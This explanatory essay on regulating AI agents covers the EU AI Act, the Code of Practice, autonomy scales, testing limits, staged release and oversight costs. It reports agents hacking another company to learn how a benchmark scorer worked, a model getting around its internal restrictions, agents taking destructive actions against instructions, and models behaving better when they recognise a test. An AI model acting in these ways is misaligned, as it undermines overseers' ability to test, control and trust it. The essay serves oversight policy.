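Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most agents are AI systems under the EU AI Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. The high-risk class covers certain regulated products and their safety components, and systems intended for one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that writes software for a shop would probably not be high-risk, even if it worked alone for days, but a system that ranks university applicants probably would be, even if a person read each ranking.

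Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to work with little human involvement. A right to override works well when a system makes a recommendation that nobody has acted on yet, but it is much less useful after an agent has already acted, for example by sending an email. They also argue that the Act tacitly assumes a system has clear boundaries and risks that stay fairly stable after release. This assumption fits the chatbots of early 2023 better than agents that gain tools and memories over time.

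### What the Code of Practice adds

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives much more detail (GPAI means general-purpose AI). Signing the code is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they meet the Act's duties. According to the Commission, the chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

Signatories have to consider a long list of possible sources of risk. Some are capabilities, such as operating autonomously, planning over long horizons, using a computer, and detecting when a test is under way. Others are "affordances", the conditions under which a model runs. These include rapid inference (fast output), parallelisation (running many copies at once), the degree of human oversight, and computing power that lets a model work faster.

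Scientists, AI companies and government institutes drew up a third set of rules after meeting in Singapore in May 2026. It consists of ten non-binding principles for managing agents. The principle on human oversight is based on the view that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends that people instead make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky and reversible an action is.

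| Property | AI Act, Recital 111 | Code of Practice | Singapore oversight principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long unattended work | Level of autonomy | Autonomy, long-horizon planning, level of oversight | Longer chains of actions |
| Operating speed | Not named | Rapid inference, extra computing power | Not named |
| Many copies | Scalability | Parallelisation | Sub-agents only |
| Shared learning | Not named | Learning new tasks, but not sharing between copies | Not named |
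| Interfaces beyond text | Modalities, tools | Modalities, computer use, physical systems | Not named |
| What follows | The Commission may add the model to the systemic-risk group | The developer sets risk tiers and may not proceed if the risk is unacceptable | People decide at set points, and fewer as the agent proves reliable |

Shared learning is the clearest omission. All three sets of rules also lack a unit for measuring a system's speed or counting its copies, which is a more practical problem than leaving out a term.

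In July 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a roundtable with Google DeepMind on where AI was heading. The summary lists five ways developers were extending their systems: more modalities, tools, better planning, larger memories, and more interaction between AI systems. It doesn't include how fast systems run or how many of them are running. These factors change how much AI systems do rather than what they can do, which may be why people who study capabilities tend to leave them out.

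### Risk tiers made of capabilities

Under the European Commission's code, each developer writes its own safety framework and divides every major risk into tiers. Each tier must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, though the developer may add other measures. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and assess it again.

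The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined AI Safety Levels by the dangerous things a model could do and set measures for containing and releasing models at each level.

A developer could, for example, set a tier at an 80% time horizon of 40 hours. This is measurable in principle, though METR's tests already become unreliable above 16 hours. But a model running as ten slow copies would be in the same tier as the same model running as 10,000 fast ones, because its capabilities are identical. The tier would therefore account for the first property in the table but not the next two.

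The Code gives developers a way to fix this. Before release, a developer must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would stop being true. Those conditions could include running more than 1,000 copies at once or generating more than 200 tokens a second. Crossing either threshold would oblige the developer to update its report to the EU's AI Office, just as a new tool or a large change in computing power can. But developers don't have to choose conditions this specific, and vague ones constrain them less.

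The deadlines for reporting accidents have a similar gap. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved, so a developer that watches its agents less closely has more time to report. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the intrusion at Hugging Face, and under this rule those nine days wouldn't count toward the deadline.

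### Two ways to grade autonomy

Rules that treat a closely watched agent differently from one that runs alone need a scale of autonomy. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) propose one in *Position*, a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. They grade capability and autonomy separately. Greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level people should use. For example, someone teaching a new driver might choose a car with no automation even when cars can drive themselves.

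Their autonomy scale runs from 0, where a person does everything, to 5:

1. The AI is a tool for small sub-tasks.
2. It is a consultant that does substantial work, but only when asked.
3. It is a collaborator on equal terms.
4. It is an expert that leads the work, while the person gives guidance and feedback.
5. It is an agent, fully autonomous.

Kevin Feng and colleagues proposed a different scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), based on what is left for the user to do. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work. At higher levels the user becomes, in order, a collaborator, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, an approver who decides only in risky or pre-arranged cases, and an observer who can stop the agent. In the other scale, "consultant" refers to the AI.

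Here is how the two scales would probably grade the same coding agent in three uses:

| Use of the agent | Morris and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| It writes a function on request, and the programmer decides what to do with it | 2, AI as consultant | 1, user as operator |
| It works through a list of bugs and asks before risky commands | 4, AI as expert | 4, user as approver |
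| It runs overnight with all approvals off, and the programmer can stop it | Set up like 5, but may not qualify | 5, user as observer |

The difference in the first row comes mostly from where each scale starts. In the last row, the researchers disagree about what the top level requires. Feng and colleagues require only that the approvals be turned off. Morris and colleagues also require that the AI can act in line with people's wishes without constant oversight and consult them when needed. Their 2023 table lists no system at that level. An unsupervised agent that deletes a database could therefore be at level 5 under Feng's definition but not under Morris's.

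A supervisor needs to know both the user's role and whether the agent meets Morris's standard. Anyone can read the user's current role from the settings, but somebody has to test the agent against the standard. If the agent doesn't meet it yet, that is a reason not to choose those settings. Neither scale accounts for the number of copies, so one unattended agent and 10,000 of them get the same grade.

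### Why a test before release can miss all this

Pre-release tests are usually short, use few copies and take place in a closed environment. The European Commission's code, however, requires testers to have enough computing for long runs and a set-up that matches the tools and software users are likely to have. For most risks and methods, it treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period. Only two runs as long as Claude's 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would fit into those four weeks one after the other, so testers who want more have to do some in parallel.

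The length of a test matters because safeguards can fail as an agent's context grows. When the context fills up, the software that condenses it can drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions against explicit instructions. It also cites research in which models' refusal rates shifted by 30 to 70% once the context passed 100,000 tokens. A test that ends after 20,000 tokens can't detect either problem.

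The Code also mentions extra computing for "parallel execution", which lets testers run a thousand separate tests at once. This doesn't show how copies behave together, because agents in separate tests never interact and so could not have set up July's message board.

The closed setting is the hardest limit to remove. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 benchmarks for agent safety and found that they mostly test tightly limited agents in sandboxes, which are sealed practice environments. The realism of the environment affected how safe the agents appeared. When Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks, the rankings hardly agreed, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical order). A developer that defines a risk tier by a single safety benchmark could therefore get a reassuring or alarming result depending on which benchmark it picked.

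A change of surroundings can greatly affect how well an AI system performs, as an office vending machine experiment recounted by Gardhouse and colleagues shows. Anthropic had Claude run the machine as a small business, and it lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts. Months later, with better models and a second AI agent as its "CEO", it did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then moved to the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The difference was probably that the journalists tried to outwit the system, which is hard to simulate in a sandbox.

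### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two. Suppose it misbehaves in 2% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share $r$ of tests, the testers will measure

$$2\% \times (1-r).$$

When the model recognizes 50% of the tests, testers measure a rate of 1%. The measured rate falls to 0.4% at 80% recognition and 0.1% at 95%. Running more tests makes the measurement more precise but does not correct this error.

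In July 2025 the European Commission's code listed a model's ability to recognise a test as a potential source of risk, and required techniques that make a model less likely to underperform deliberately. By mid-2026 the group that met in Singapore considered behaviour that undermines control, including awareness of evaluations, a major practical challenge for safety testing.

Some of the most concrete evidence comes from the July attack, in which agents behaved worse because they knew they were in a benchmark. They broke into another company's systems largely to find out how the scorer worked. Recognition can therefore bias a test in either direction, but the formula covers only the case where it makes a model look better. Recognition is also hard to measure, because a model may notice a test without writing that it has.

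It helps to make tests more realistic and to compare their results with behaviour in real use. If an agent oversteps in 0.4% of test cases and 2% of comparable real ones, the test has understated the problem. The Code calls for signatories to keep monitoring a model after release and to give outside evaluators access to its written reasoning where it exists. Participants in CSET's roundtable had already called capability tests a "productive first step" that could at best give an early indication of some risks.

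### Releasing a system in stages

Tests leave many questions unanswered, so the first months of use are partly a test too, and a developer can plan them to limit the harm from mistakes. The Code's examples include giving access only to vetted users at first, widening access as monitoring results come in, and withholding the weights. Anthropic's split between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 follows this approach, and OpenAI also restricts GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities by user group.

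Many developers first deploy a system to their own staff, who can report problems quickly and switch it off. This is sensible, but it is less safe than it sounds because internal agents often have more access and fewer safeguards than the product will have. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, and OpenAI's persistent long-running model got around its restrictions during limited internal use.

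Within each stage, the operator can cap the properties directly:

| Cap on | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run length | Forgotten instructions, drift away from the task | A new run that continues from the old one's notes |
| Speed | The output that piles up before anyone looks | The number of agents |
| Copies | Total activity, and the size of any group that forms | What each agent may do |
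| Permissions | The damage one mistake can cause | How many mistakes there are |

A cap on how long an agent can run works better in tokens or actions than in hours. An agent writes about 190,000 tokens an hour at 54 tokens a second and 2.7 million at 750, so a company that switches from the slower service to the faster one lets the agent write 14 times as much under the same hourly limit.

Operators also need to be able to pause a system and undo its work. They can pause it gradually, first slowing the agent's use of tools, then cutting off its access to sensitive data, and shutting it down completely only if that fails. Software can make undoing practical by grouping an agent's actions into bundles that a person can reverse together. An early version of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, used similarly graduated permissions. It asked the user before taking actions with real consequences,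 required the user to watch while it was on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some risky tasks altogether.

None of these limits holds once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run as many copies of the model as their hardware allows, at any speed, and the developer can't recall the weights. Deciding to publish them is therefore close to deciding about every later use at once.

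### What tight oversight costs

The obvious objection is that an autonomous system isn't worth having if it needs constant supervision. If an agent does eight hours of human work in ten minutes and a person needs four hours to check it, about half of the time saved is lost. If checking takes eight hours, the company saves no time. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about competition also applies, because a company that checks everything may lose its customers to one that checks nothing.

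The Singapore principle takes the common position that developers should start with strict oversight and relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates good performance. This is better than what often happens now, when people stop checking because they are tired of it.

But proof takes time. Suppose $N$ agents work for $T$ weeks without a serious fault. The true rate could still be as high as about $3/(NT)$ faults per agent per week, at 95% confidence. If the company then runs $k$ times as many agents, it could see up to

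$$kN \times \frac{3}{NT} = \frac{3k}{T}$$

serious faults a week. To be confident of no more than one a week on average, it needs $T = 3k$ clean weeks before each expansion, which is six weeks to double the number of agents and 30 weeks to multiply it by ten. Going from 10 agents to 10,000 would take about 60 weeks of doublings, or 90 weeks in three large steps.

Few companies will wait that long, and the calculation relies on some optimistic assumptions. It assumes that a larger group behaves like a smaller one, which was not true on the message board, and that the model stays the same. A model that receives a major update every ten weeks, as GPT-4o did, would have time for one doubling before the evidence became partly outdated.

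Making faults less serious is much faster than proving them rare. If backups and narrow permissions let the company tolerate 50 faults a week instead of one, the same calculation requires only about four days without a fault before a tenfold expansion. The company can also give an agent more autonomy in one kind of work at a time. Six months of editing code on a separate branch without trouble justifies more freedom in that work, but it is little evidence of how the agent would handle the payroll.
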